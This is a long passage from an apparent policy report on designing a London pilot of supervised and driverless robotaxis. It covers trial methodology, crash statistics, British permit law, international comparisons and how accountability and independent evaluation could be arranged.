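Once organisers know what to measure and record, they still have to choose the drivers, routes, comparison groups and length of the pilot. The standard European method for road trials of driver assistance is called FESTA, after the EU project in which researchers developed it in 2007 and 2008. A later project, L3Pilot, adapted it for prototype automated cars. FESTA is a good starting point for a pilot of human control, but some of the claims people most want to test would require far more driving than any pilot could include.

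### From field trials to pilots

The FESTA handbook arranges a trial in a V. Researchers work down the left side from a description of the system, through research questions and hypotheses, to the indicators and sensors they need. They collect the data at the bottom, then work up the right side from the analysis to the effects on safety, traffic and society. This order discourages them from collecting whatever data the car records and looking for a use later.

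A pilot of human control might test whether safety drivers know where the software is likely to fail. The indicator could be the share of the software's mistakes that drivers predict when shown paused video clips. The cars would then need forward-facing cameras, and someone would need time to select the clips.

FESTA was written for testing nearly finished products. In a field operational test, as FESTA uses the term, ordinary people use the system in daily life for weeks or months, usually with no observer in the car and no instructions about where to drive. *Methodological challenges related to real-world automated driving pilots* (Innamaa, Merat and colleagues, 2019) explains why L3Pilot could not work that way. The cars were prototypes, so trained safety drivers had to drive them first. Some ordinary drivers watched from the passenger seat, and some cars had driving-school pedals so that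 an observer could intervene. As the technology matured, ordinary drivers took the wheel in some of the studies.

Such a pilot gives only indirect evidence about the eventual product. In *Applying the FESTA methodology to automated driving pilots*, Innamaa, Louw and colleagues (2020) therefore recommend describing the prototype, the expected product and the differences between them. A London pilot would need the same description, because a company may want to use results from supervised cars to support an application for driverless ones. Innamaa and colleagues also include a pre-test, in which the team runs every step on a small scale, from handling participants to analysing the data, because the team will have little chance to correct mistakes once the real data collection begins.

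L3Pilot ran from 2017 to 2021 with 70 vehicles. They covered 200,000 km of motorway in automated mode and another 200,000 km under manual control for comparison, according to the Swedish university Chalmers (2021). Its researchers found that drivers took up to 10 seconds to respond fully to a takeover request, and that their attention to the road ahead returned to normal only after about 15 seconds. The request itself could make drivers look away from the road, towards the instruments. The researchers found this effect without needing millions of miles of driving, and crash statistics would not have revealed it.

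L3Pilot's rule for publishing results would not suit a pilot that tests human control. To protect manufacturers, the partners published results for an automated function only if they had tested it at more than one site, and they merged the results so that nobody could rank the companies. But responsibility belongs to specific people in specific companies. If engineers at one firm understand their software and those at another do not, averaging their results hides the problem.

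### What fifteen cars cannot show

Suppose that a pilot covers n miles without a death, and that deaths occur independently at a constant rate of r per mile. The probability of seeing none is e^(−rn). The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of r at which this probability falls to 5%:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Assuming each of London's fifteen cars drove 30,000 miles in a year, they would cover 450,000 miles together. A year without a death would then rule out only rates above about 670 deaths per 100 million miles. The American rate in 2025 was 1.10, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026). Great Britain's rate was about 0.45, based on the 1,538 deaths reported by the transport research company TRL (2026) and the 342.6 billion vehicle miles in *Road traffic estimates in Great Britain 2025* (2026).

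| Human driving | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles | Miles without a death needed to match it | Time for fifteen cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2025 | 1.10 | 273 million | About 600 years |
| Great Britain, 2025 | 0.45 | 668 million | About 1,500 years |

NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) reports that the American rate fell to 0.99 in the first quarter of 2026, which would raise the requirement to 303 million miles. As cars and roads get safer, it takes longer to show that a new vehicle is no worse. The national figures also include motorways and country roads, so London would need its own figure.

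These distances are enough only if nobody dies. A car with half the average death rate would still have a 78% chance (1 − e^(−1.5)) of being involved in at least one death over the same distance, and the organisers would then have to test it over a longer one.

Ordinary crashes are more common, but still too rare to judge a fifteen-car pilot by after one year. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that human drivers in four American urban areas were involved in 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. At that rate, fifteen cars would average about 1.8 crashes a year and have a 16% chance of none, so a year without a crash would be weak evidence that the cars drove better than people, even if no safety driver had helped them.

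### What they can show

A small pilot is much better suited to measuring events that happen every day than rare ones. If remote assistants handle 190 of 200 requests correctly, their success rate is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 91% to 97% (by Wilson's method, which works well for proportions near 100%). This result would satisfy a city that required 85% but not one that required 99%, and a city that required 95% would need more data.

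This interval assumes that the 200 answers are independent, but answers from the same person tend to resemble each other. A standard correction replaces the number of requests, n, with a smaller effective number:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of requests per assistant and ρ measures how alike one assistant's results are, from 0 for no more alike than anyone else's to 1 for identical. If five assistants answer 40 requests each and ρ is 0.05, the 200 requests are worth only about 68, and the interval widens to about 87% to 98%. With twenty assistants answering ten each, it would be about 90% to 98%. A pilot therefore learns more by testing additional people than by asking the same few more questions.

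The organisers should also check who made the errors. If one assistant made all ten, that person needs retraining, and the average does not reflect any individual assistant's performance.

The rule of 3/n also works for proportions. If testers plant 60 errors and none is missed, the miss rate is below about 5%, and if they plant 300 and none is missed, it is below 1%. This again assumes that the trials are independent. Testers can run 60 such trials on a test track in a few weeks, but they might wait years for 60 comparable errors on the road.

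### Where to test what

The first tests should be done in simulators and on closed tracks, because they may show that a system isn't ready for the road. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe in simulation and on the University of Michigan's test track. It had only 6 of the 14 abilities they looked for, and crashed about once every 330 miles. At that rate, fifteen unsupervised cars would crash about 1,350 times in 450,000 miles. Autoware is not Wayve's software, so we can't infer from these results how the London cars would perform. The tests also uncovered previously unknown unsafe situations without exposing pedestrians to them.

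This stage should also include silent failures. A driver could supervise an uneventful drive for 40 minutes before the car makes one planted error. Sixty such drives, preferably divided among at least twenty drivers, would take 40 hours in total. Some additional drives, unlike those in the Delft simulator study, should contain no error, so that drivers cannot count on one.

On public roads, the pilot should study ordinary supervision by tracking how often drivers intervene, what they understood when they did, and whether they stay attentive over months. It could begin on a few streets in daylight, then add darkness, rain and busier districts as the staff pass tests for those conditions. Tests of how remote staff handle a surge of requests can run at the same time, since the requests are simulated.

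Testers can use replay to study events that are too rare to wait for and too dangerous to stage. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. This is useful evidence about familiar dangers, but human crashes cannot include the kinds that only automated cars cause, such as the Cruise dragging. Testers should therefore also replay near misses and odd behaviour from the pilot.

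### Compared with whom?

Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers in the same areas, including drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars, because it wants to know how its cars change the status quo. It also cites a study of insurance claims that used newer cars as a second comparison. In that study, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general and 90% fewer than recent models, so the choice of comparison made little difference.

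The choice of benchmark could matter more for supervised cars. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes Tesla's claim that cars using Full Self-Driving (Supervised) travel about 5.1 million miles per major collision, against about 0.7 million for an American benchmark. Many cars in the benchmark are older and have no safety technology. A comparison with manually driven Teslas would be fairer, though it could still favor the automation if drivers use it on easier roads.

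In London, the natural comparison is with Uber's ordinary private-hire trips on the same streets at the same hours. Waymo says there are no suitable public data on taxis and ride-hailing, but Uber has its own records. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a similar comparison by Chen and Shladover of Uber drivers, supervised automated cars and driverless cars in San Francisco.

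A pilot that tests human control also needs to compare ways of organising supervision. For example, the company could give a randomly chosen half of its safety drivers a weekly briefing from engineers about the software's known weaknesses. Researchers would then test whether these drivers catch more planted errors than the others. With twenty drivers in each group, they would reliably detect only a large effect, of about 0.9 standard deviations. Briefed drivers might also share what they learn with the others, which would make any benefit harder to detect.

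### Criteria and stopping rules

The organisers should publish their questions, measures, comparison groups and pass criteria before the first trip, so that they can't later choose whichever result looks best. Waymo says that it publishes its benchmarks and methods in advance, and evaluates an outcome only when it calculates that it has enough miles to detect a difference. A smaller pilot should do the same, especially because chance affects small samples more.

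They also need rules for stopping early. Suppose they will accept a 5% error rate from remote assistants on recorded test scenes. They could pause the pilot if six or more of the first 50 answers are wrong. This rule causes a needless pause about 4% of the time if the true error rate is 5%, and triggers a pause about 95% of the time if the true rate is 20%. Some events should stop the pilot immediately, such as an injury that nobody can explain or a drill in which nobody manages to halt the fleet.

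Stopping early because the results look good is riskier. If the organisers check the data five times and declare success the first time p falls below 0.05, a measure with no real effect has about a 14% chance of passing. They should either wait until the planned end or use a stricter threshold for the earlier checks.

### When the drivers and the software change

New safety drivers are probably more watchful than those who have had months of smooth trips, and new passengers may be more curious or nervous than experienced ones. Innamaa and colleagues warn that people's reactions are hard to generalise when they have limited experience with a system. A pilot should therefore repeat its main tests, for instance after one, three and nine months, and report the first month separately.

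If all the drivers begin on the same day, their experience grows while the weather changes and the company updates the software, so researchers cannot tell which of these caused a change in performance. Starting a third of the drivers every three months lets researchers compare new and experienced drivers on the same software version in the same season.

Software updates are a problem for any long trial. Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases because each release has too few to analyze separately. That is reasonable for estimating the overall effect of its service, but what a driver has learned about one version may be wrong for the next. The pilot would also cover too few miles to estimate a crash rate for each version. If the software changed every month, each version would cover 37,500 miles, and a month without a crash would rule out only crash rates above 80 per million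 miles.

Freezing the software for the whole year would solve this, but it could leave a known fault in cars on the road. It would be better to schedule ordinary updates every three months and allow urgent safety fixes at any time. After each change, testers would run the same set of replays to find out which behaviours had changed and therefore what the drivers' retests should cover. L3Pilot's method also requires a record of what changed, when, and how it may have affected the users and the car.

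### Does a good crash record make human control unnecessary?

A critic could argue that if a vehicle injures far fewer people than human drivers do, it may not matter whether an engineer feels responsible for it, and that delaying the vehicle to find out could lead to avoidable deaths. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of American state road safety offices, said that these technologies should be "judged by consistent data collected over millions of miles", Smart Cities Dive reported.

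By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than its benchmark for human drivers, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths.

In the largest recent study from outside Waymo, Teoh and colleagues examined about 50 million of the company's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies have to report minor crashes that most people never would, so the researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They counted 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, which was 68% below the human rate (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). None of the crashes was fatal.

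There are several criticisms of these figures:

- **The benchmark matters.** For San Francisco, Waymo assumes 6.71 human crashes with injuries per million miles. Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 across the wider urban area. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported crashes and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Both adjustments are defensible, but Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 90% below its own benchmark and only about 47% below the IIHS figure. The two sources also use different years and definitions, so this comparison is rough.
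- **Many of the cars were empty.** Nobody inside an empty car can be hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared crashes of driverless cars from several companies with human ones and found that this explains about 42% of the difference in how often a crash injured someone. Waymo replies that crashes in which airbags deployed, which do not depend on passengers, fell by a similar amount.
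- **The companies describe their own crashes.** Jang found that in at least 20 of 112 crashes in which an airbag deployed, the company's description did not mention it.
- **The roads are limited.** Both comparisons leave out motorways, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that have been mapped beforehand.
- **Small groups remain uncertain.** Teoh and colleagues counted only three crashes with cyclists. That put Waymo's rate anywhere from 62% below the human rate to 3.7 times as high. Waymo's newer and larger dataset has 9 crashes that injured cyclists, where its benchmark predicts 65.

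These criticisms cast more doubt on the size of the benefit than on its existence. Studies using different methods have found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers where they operate. The effect on deaths is still unknown. At the 2025 American rate, 271.3 million miles of human driving would lead to about three deaths, and Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a meaningful comparison. The results do not apply to Wayve, which uses different software in a different city.

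We can learn little about responsibility from crash figures. Waymo leaves fault out of its figures because fault is a legal question. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes. Their judgment identifies a vehicle, but not the people who approved its software or knew about its weaknesses.

The critic is right that requiring a person to approve every difficult manoeuvre can make a good system worse, as the school bus case in Austin showed. But neither tracking nor tracing requires constant intervention.

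Waymo's record also depends partly on people. The company says remote assistance is one reason it has been able to expand safely, and it checks each software release against safety criteria before using it. Its crash rate therefore reflects both the cars and the organisation that runs them. If an update made the cars more dangerous, the crash statistics might take months to show it, and someone would need the knowledge and authority to withdraw the update sooner. Even Teoh and colleagues say that a lower crash rate than humans' does not by itself make a driverless service "safe".

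A city should still take a good record into account. It could reasonably ask for less direct supervision of a service that has driven 271 million miles than of one with fifteen cars. A new service has no such record for the city to rely on.

### Claims and pass criteria

The table lists the tests, with a dagger (†) marking each threshold that no source has established. These thresholds are starting points that the organisers would have to defend to the authorities and to other road users, who never agreed to take part.

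| Claim | Measure | Setting | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety drivers catch silent failures | Planted errors caught in time, after a long uneventful stretch | Simulator and test track | No misses in 60 trials, with at least 20 drivers† |
| Remote assistants answer correctly | Answers to recorded scenes with known solutions | Operations centre | 95% interval, corrected for repeated answers by the same people, entirely above 90%† |
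| One person both understands the system and accepts responsibility | Repaired evaluation cascade score, from independent raters | Knowledge tests, drills and interviews | At least 4 out of 5† |
| The vehicle responds to human reasons | Change in behaviour when testers alter one feature of a scene | Replay, with some checks on a track | Expected direction in at least 95% of altered scenes†; never closer to a cyclist than the agreed minimum distance† |
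| Supervision does not deteriorate | Difference in missed errors between the first and ninth months | Test track | 95% interval rules out an increase of 10 percentage points or more† |
| Investigators can trace a decision | Time needed to find the people who approved a chosen behaviour | Unannounced drill with the pilot's records | All of them identified within five working days† |
| The service crashes less often than human drivers | Police-reportable crashes per million miles | Public roads, with a much larger fleet | 95% interval entirely below the local human rate; fifteen cars cannot settle this in a year |
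| The service is no deadlier than human driving | Deaths per mile | Public roads, over many years | At the British average, no deaths in about 670 million miles; no small pilot can test this |

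## Which institutions would have to run, judge and act on a pilot?

Pass criteria have little effect unless somebody is required to act when a pilot fails them. A company would run the service, but someone outside the company should judge the results, and a public authority needs the legal power to restrict or stop the cars. Britain already has institutions that could do most of this work, but its published rules do not yet require any of them to test whether the people involved can really control the vehicles.

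### Britain's route with a driver

The Uber and Wayve cars in London run under private-hire law, which also covers ordinary minicabs. Popa explains that this makes the licensed driver legally responsible for the car throughout the journey, even while the software is driving. The driver is therefore clearly the first person to be held responsible after a crash, whether or not they understand when the software is likely to fail.

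TfL licenses both the cars and the drivers on this route. When the one-year trial ends, TfL could ask for evidence of how well the drivers supervise the cars before it agrees to another trial.

### Britain's route without a driver

Since 15 May 2026, companies have also been able to apply for an automated passenger services permit under Part 5 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. The permit replaces taxi, private-hire or bus licensing for the service it covers. Most of the rest of the Act is not yet in force, and the government plans to implement it fully in the second half of 2027. Until then, the government wants small deployments that show the benefits and problems of such services, according to its guidance *Automated passenger service permits* (2026).

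A company that wants to carry passengers with no driver during this pilot period needs three things:

- an exemption order from the Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA), because an empty car breaks existing rules, such as the one against leaving a vehicle unattended;
- a listing by the transport secretary as a vehicle that can safely drive itself, which makes the insurer liable for accidents the car causes while doing so;
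- a passenger permit from the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA).

The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) sets out how the two agencies will judge applications. The VCA audits the developer's processes, assesses its safety case and runs spot tests on roads, on tracks and in simulation. The DVSA visits the operations centre before launch and may make random inspections afterwards. Remote staff may only advise the vehicle, so remote driving falls outside the scheme. The company must show suitable training, working hours and fatigue plans, and a practical assessment checks the remote connection's delay and coverage.

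These checks go well beyond the voluntary code for trials with safety drivers, but they mostly establish that a company has a sound system for managing its staff. An assistant could have a training certificate, reasonable shifts and a fast connection, and still wrongly answer "No" to a car's query about whether a school bus has its lights flashing. The guidance does not specify a test of how often staff make such mistakes.

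The company must also submit a chart of key roles, name someone to sign off incident reports, and appoint a single person to sign the data it discloses. The person who signs the data needs the "skills, resources and authority" to do so, but may be an outside contractor. None of the people in these roles has to understand the software's weaknesses or have the power to change it, although tracing would require this of at least one person.

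### The responsible companies from 2027

Once the whole Act is in force, a driverless car will need organisations in two roles, though one company may fill both. An *authorised self-driving entity*, probably the developer or manufacturer, will have general responsibility for keeping the vehicle safe and legal when it drives itself. A *no-user-in-charge operator* will be responsible for detecting and responding to problems during journeys. The permit holder will then deal mainly with passenger matters, such as accessibility and safeguarding. During the pilot period, the permit holder and its partners must cover all these responsibilities between them.

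Other cars will still need a responsible person in the driver's seat, called a user-in-charge. If such a car must be able to hand over control, the rules must aim to give that person enough time to prepare, and the car must cope safely if they do not respond. The Act does not specify how many seconds they should get. A pilot could help set that number, as L3Pilot did when it found that drivers took up to 10 seconds to respond fully.

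This scheme closes part of the responsibility gap, because a company cannot escape its duties by blaming the person in the car. Part of the gap remains because a company, unlike a person, has no understanding of its own. The Act lets the government require each company to nominate a consenting individual to be responsible for the information the company provides. That person would answer for the accuracy of a report about the software but might have no say in the software itself.

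The transport secretary will be able to suspend an authorisation while investigating a suspected problem. Grounds for action include a traffic infraction by the vehicle and a failure to meet an authorisation requirement. Poor human control is not a separate ground, but the government could make it one by adding tests of staff to those requirements.

On tracking, the Act's self-driving test covers only two kinds of reason. The vehicle must travel to an acceptably safe standard and have an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. A car could pass while regularly holding up buses or unnerving cyclists. In London, the city would have to address those effects when deciding whether to give its consent.

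### What London can decide

The DVSA cannot grant a permit for a taxi-like service in London unless TfL consents. TfL has six weeks to decide. If it misses the deadline, or refuses without giving written reasons, the law treats it as having consented. The DVSA can later suspend a permit without TfL's consent, though it must notify TfL and consider its views.

Connick, replying to the London Assembly for the transport department in June, defended this arrangement, citing consistent safety standards and national expertise, and said there were no plans to change it. This is a good argument for having one agency judge the driving software, since it would be wasteful for every council to repeat that work. It is a much less convincing argument for national control over the number of cars on a congested street, which a city is better placed to judge.

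The Assembly's transport committee wants more local power, with TfL issuing and withdrawing permits and setting fleet limits when the full rules arrive in 2027, according to EconoTimes. *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout* (Wright, 2026) says the committee's October report called for strict safety standards, closer liaison with the police and emergency services, comprehensive data sharing and compulsory monitoring of the miles cars drive empty. The Mayor is lobbying for greater powers and has raised the possibility of a cap.

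TfL's strategy director, Christine Calderato, told the committee that TfL could not put conditions on a permit and had "no further ongoing role once vehicles are out on the street". That is a serious limitation, but TfL still has leverage because a company needs its consent. Before the formal request for consent, TfL can say what it would accept, and the company can change its application. TfL could ask for a plan to test human control at that stage, and the DVSA could then make the plan a condition of the permit. The company also needs TfL's consent again to add cars, so TfL could agree to a small fleet and ask to see the results before agreeing to a larger one.

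Pilot permits will last about 12 to 18 months, and a holder must apply for renewal between six and two months before the permit expires, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport adopted Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations* (2026). With a 12-month permit, the application is due by the end of the tenth month, which would leave only one month to analyse the results of a retest of drivers after nine months. An 18-month permit would leave seven months.

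Nobody has yet had to apply these rules. None of the three prospective operators in London had formally applied for a permit by mid-October, according to Wright, and none appears to have received one since. In August, the committee's chair said she would not yet expect TfL to consent to full autonomous operation, the London Assembly reports.

The *Automated passenger service permits* guidance confirms that a permit under the new scheme can also cover a trial with safety drivers, if the trial aims to develop self-driving vehicles. Uber and Wayve did not need a permit because their cars already fit private-hire law. But a permit would be better for a pilot of human control, because the DVSA could attach conditions on testing and data.

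### How other countries divide the work

Germany comes closest to putting tracing into law. Its 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a *technical supervisor* for every driverless vehicle. The supervisor must be a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle remotely and approve a manoeuvre when the vehicle cannot continue by itself. A 2022 ordinance set technical qualifications for the job, such as an engineering degree. The federal motor transport authority, the KBA, approves the vehicle, and state authorities approve the area where it may operate.

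The German law at least ensures that there is someone to question. An engineering degree, though, is weak evidence that a supervisor will notice a half-hidden cyclist near the end of a night shift. Testing supervisors on recorded scenes during a pilot would provide better evidence. Since December 2025, a separate German ordinance, limited to five years, has also allowed remote driving.

The Dutch law on experiments with self-driving vehicles, in force since July 2019, is closer in purpose to a pilot. It lets the minister exempt a test from existing rules when the driver is outside the vehicle, so the government can learn what permanent rules it needs. The vehicle authority RDW handles applications, with advice from road authorities, the police and road safety researchers. Such a permit could naturally include a condition that the company test its remote staff.

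EU and UN rules deal mainly with the vehicle and its manufacturer. Under EU law, one country's authority approves a vehicle type and the others recognise the approval, but each country still decides whether and how a driverless service may operate on its roads. The UN regulations that governments approved in June 2026 set common requirements for manufacturers, but the UN does not issue permits or stop vehicles. Britain's pilot scheme borrows heavily from the draft of those regulations, so British tests of human control could later help other countries.

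In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards. NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls, but states decide who may operate a service. In California, a company needs permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test or deploy driverless cars, and from the Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers. Cities cannot veto these permits, and in August 2023 the commission let Waymo and Cruise expand in San Francisco over the city's objections. The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise two months later.

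A California law that took effect on 1 July 2026 lets police issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. It also requires companies to direct their cars away from an area when emergency services ask. This gives the people on the scene some influence over the fleet that they lacked in the early years of the San Francisco services.

The table compares the arrangements for operating a service.

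| Arrangement | Who is answerable? | Who sees the data? | Who can stop it? | What checks apply to the human? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, private hire | The driver, for the driving | The trial code expects companies to record and share safety data, but is not binding | TfL, through its licences | Licence and training |
| Britain, driverless pilot | Permit holder and partners; the insurer pays for accidents | Transport department and its agencies, which may share it | DVSA and the transport secretary | Inspection of training, fatigue plans and remote systems |
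| Germany | Vehicle keeper, manufacturer and technical supervisor | KBA, on request | KBA and state authorities | Technical qualifications |
| Netherlands, experiments | Permit holder | The authorities, under the permit | The minister | Advisers assess each experiment |
| California | Permit holder | State regulators and NHTSA | State regulators; NHTSA through recalls | Company certifies remote operators' training for driverless tests |

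None of these checks includes a general requirement for independent, unannounced tests of how often staff miss the vehicle's errors. Under each arrangement, an authority can stop the cars, but it might not learn that supervision is getting worse until something goes wrong.

### Changing the rules in response to evidence

*A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (2025) reports on a workshop that researchers at Delft held with 11 invited experts from universities, research institutes, industry and government. The experts observed that naming a liable party does not settle who is really responsible, so the underlying problem may persist. They also thought that existing policies were vague, that regulators interpreted them differently, and that manufacturers seemed to know too little about traffic systems and driver training.

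One proposal is to form *learning communities*, in which governments, manufacturers and researchers share what they know. These would work best if each focused on one use, such as trucks or public transport, because its members would then face the same problems. A London group could include Uber, Wayve, TfL and the emergency services, though rival companies may not want to discuss their mistakes with one another. An evaluator could collect each company's cases in confidence and share the lessons without naming the companies.

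The experts also wanted drivers to be assessed continuously, with modular training and longer simulator sessions, so that drivers' skills keep up with the software. They proposed a matching "dynamic" certification for vehicles, which would cover software updates as well as the original product. Both ideas support retesting after an update. The experts also mentioned real-time certification, but that is much further off. They acknowledged that it needs fundamental research into how a vehicle ought to behave and how to assess it continuously.

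These proposals are expert opinion, and nobody at the workshop tested whether they work. The organisers opened with a presentation on the importance of meaningful human control, so unsurprisingly the participants agreed it was essential. The paper also wrongly treats level 3 drivers as supervisors, and an assessment based on that description would test the wrong skill.

Calvert and colleagues use the term "explicit distal updating" for deliberate changes that people outside the vehicle make to its software, its drivers' training or the rules. They see designers and regulators as best placed to make such changes. For example, Tesla locked its screen games soon after an American investigation began.

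They also suggest that designers leave a margin for differences between the car's built-in reasons and people's actual reasons. They write this as

Reasons_vehicle → Reasons_human + b,

where b is a safety buffer, such as extra time for a takeover or a request for confirmation. Reasons and seconds cannot literally be added together, so this is a reminder for designers and not a formula. But it suggests a sensible way to run a pilot. The cars could start with generous buffers, and the company could reduce them only when agreed evidence supported it.

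Aviation shows how this approach can work and how it can fail. Calvert and colleagues attribute airlines' low accident rate partly to gradual automation, systematic training and the reporting of all incidents. Yet two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a new automatic system acted on faulty sensor data. The pilots did not know about the system because the industry, despite its mature safety practices, had changed the aircraft without informing them.

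The weakness of Calvert and colleagues' process is that it doesn't require anyone to act. A crash or near miss is only a possible trigger for change, and a manufacturer "may" decide to make one. A pilot needs to specify who must act and by when.

### The arrangements a pilot needs

Some of the necessary arrangements already exist in Britain, though with different legal force. The right-hand column contains proposals, not current requirements.

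| Arrangement | What exists in Britain | What a pilot should add |
|---|---|---|
| A named owner for each role | *Guidance:* named people for key roles, incident reports and data. *Law, not yet in force:* responsible companies | A named person for each major decision, with the knowledge and power to make it |
| An independent evaluator | *Guidance:* the department or a third party may arrange interviews and surveys | An evaluator who can test staff and publish without the company's approval |
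| Data access | *Guidance:* a data-sharing agreement; a breach may cost the company its exemption order | A permit condition that also covers test results and access to staff |
| Power to suspend | *Law:* the DVSA can suspend a permit for the transport secretary | Agreed triggers for a pause, and a right for TfL to request one |
| A duty to respond to findings | *Guidance:* incident reports contain lessons and recommendations | A deadline to change the design or rules, or explain publicly why not |

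A named person should own each decision that could change the risk, including decisions about software releases, staffing levels, the operating area and whether to stop. A safety director who cannot delay a release without the chief executive's permission does not own that decision.

The transport department would be an awkward evaluator because it also promotes the industry. It expects the pilot scheme to support thousands of jobs and unlock billions of pounds by 2035, EconoTimes reports. TfL has interests too, since it runs the buses that robotaxis would compete with. A university or research laboratory would be a better choice if it does not depend on any of the parties for future contracts. The companies could pay into a common fund, and a panel that includes TfL, the department and road users could appoint the evaluator.

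The evaluator would be separate from the inspectors provided for in the Act, who will investigate incidents to reduce future risks, without assigning blame. The inspectors would need the evaluator's records, but the evaluator should not wait for an incident before testing anyone.

The Department for Transport says it may share pilot data with local authorities, researchers and the public. It also wants to learn what part remote assistance plays in safe operation. But the agreement covers only non-personal data, which excludes drivers' test scores and interviews with engineers. The permit should therefore require the company to give the evaluator access to staff under separate privacy rules.

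An authority that can suspend a service may still hesitate when thousands of people use it. The decision is easier if the company has agreed in advance to what would trigger a suspension. TfL should be able to ask the DVSA to pause a service and receive a written answer within, say, two working days. Giving TfL its own power to suspend services would be simpler for London but would require a change in the law.

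**The duty to respond.** Suppose the evaluator finds that remote assistants wrongly clear the car to pass in 8% of scenes where a lorry hides part of a school bus. The developer could make the car wait whenever it sees a partly hidden school bus. The operator could retrain its assistants, and the DVSA could keep the cars off some streets at the end of the school day. If the same fault appeared at several companies, the department could revise its guidance for all of them. Without a deadline, each could reasonably wait for another to act. The permit could therefore give the developer and operator 30 days to propose a remedy, and the DVSA another 30 to accept it or impose its own.

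### People who never agreed to take part

Cyclists, unlike passengers, cannot choose whether to encounter a Wayve car. Medical researchers normally need each subject's informed consent. Getting that consent is impossible on a public road, where a car may pass thousands of people in a day.

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft, proposed an alternative in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016). He treats the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society and lists 16 conditions for doing it responsibly. Several limit the danger by requiring that there be no other reasonable way to gain the knowledge, and that those in charge contain the risks, expand gradually and be able and willing to stop. Others require that the subjects be informed, have some influence over the experiment and be able to withdraw. A democratically legitimate body should also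 approve the experiment, vulnerable people should have extra protection, and the risks and benefits should be fairly distributed.

Some of the conditions are easy to meet in London. Testing in simulators and on closed tracks first limits the road pilot to what researchers cannot learn elsewhere. The company can publish its operating hours and a map of the streets it uses, and mark its cars clearly. If a listed driverless car injures somebody while driving itself, the insurer is liable, so the victim can claim compensation without having to prove which engineer was at fault.

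Democratic approval is less secure. Parliament passed the Act, and TfL answers to an elected mayor, but the law counts TfL's silence as consent, which is hard to call approval. Parliament also scrutinised the details late. The permit regulations took effect on 15 May 2026, four days before a House of Lords committee drew them to the House's special attention, according to the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations 2026* (2026). For a pilot, TfL should make an explicit decision in public and give its reasons even when it agrees.

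The right to withdraw is the hardest condition to meet. People who want to avoid the cars could stay off certain streets, but they would lose the use of those streets so that a company could run a test. Organisers can reduce this loss by keeping the cars off some routes, including the streets around schools at opening and closing times. They could also give a panel of cyclists, pedestrians, disabled people and professional drivers the right to question the evaluator and demand a public review of the pilot.

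The London Assembly noted that the vehicles on trial are not wheelchair accessible. This raises a fairness problem, because a wheelchair user crossing the road would share the risks of a service they could not use. A company could meet this objection by including accessible cars with trained staff, which would also let the pilot test how well those staff help passengers.

The experiment should also have a reasonable prospect of benefiting society. The committee doubts that the companies' proposed service addresses London's transport problems. In December, the Assembly asked the Mayor and TfL to study a model led by public transport (London Assembly, *Research required on other uses for autonomous vehicle technology*, 2026). A shuttle to an isolated hospital might justify some risk that another taxi fleet in central London would not.

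Nobody asks pedestrians to consent to learner drivers or new car models, so individual consent cannot be a general requirement for road use. But society has long experience of learner drivers and has settled rules for them. The organisers of a pilot expose people to a new automated system partly because they do not yet know how it and its supervisors will perform. That gives them a stronger duty to limit the exposure, publish what they learn and stop when the results are bad.

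Londoners who opposed autonomous passenger vehicles in the London Assembly poll might still accept a small supervised trial that could expose the technology's faults. The organisers should ask them about that trial specifically, and ask again once there are results.

### The cost to companies

A pilot on these terms would require more from companies than they have to provide now. Staff would sit tests and be interviewed, engineers would prepare replays, and lawyers would have to agree on access to confidential software. If the requirements are too demanding, companies may keep to the private-hire route, where they can avoid most of them, or launch in another city.

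The tests would add little to the drivers' hours. The 60 supervised drives proposed for testing silent failures take about 40 hours, and repeating them after one, three and nine months would take 120 hours in total. If fifteen cars cover 450,000 miles in a year at an average of 12 mph, their drivers spend 37,500 hours on the road, so the tests would add about 0.3%. Hiring the track, the examiners and the raters would probably cost more than the drivers' time, and interviews would take up senior engineers' time.

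These costs are harder for small companies to bear. The same 120 hours would take up 1.6% of driving time for a fleet of three cars. The department could reduce the difference by paying for a shared library of test scenes and booking track time for several companies together. It should not waive the tests for small companies, since a badly supervised car is equally dangerous to a pedestrian whoever owns it.

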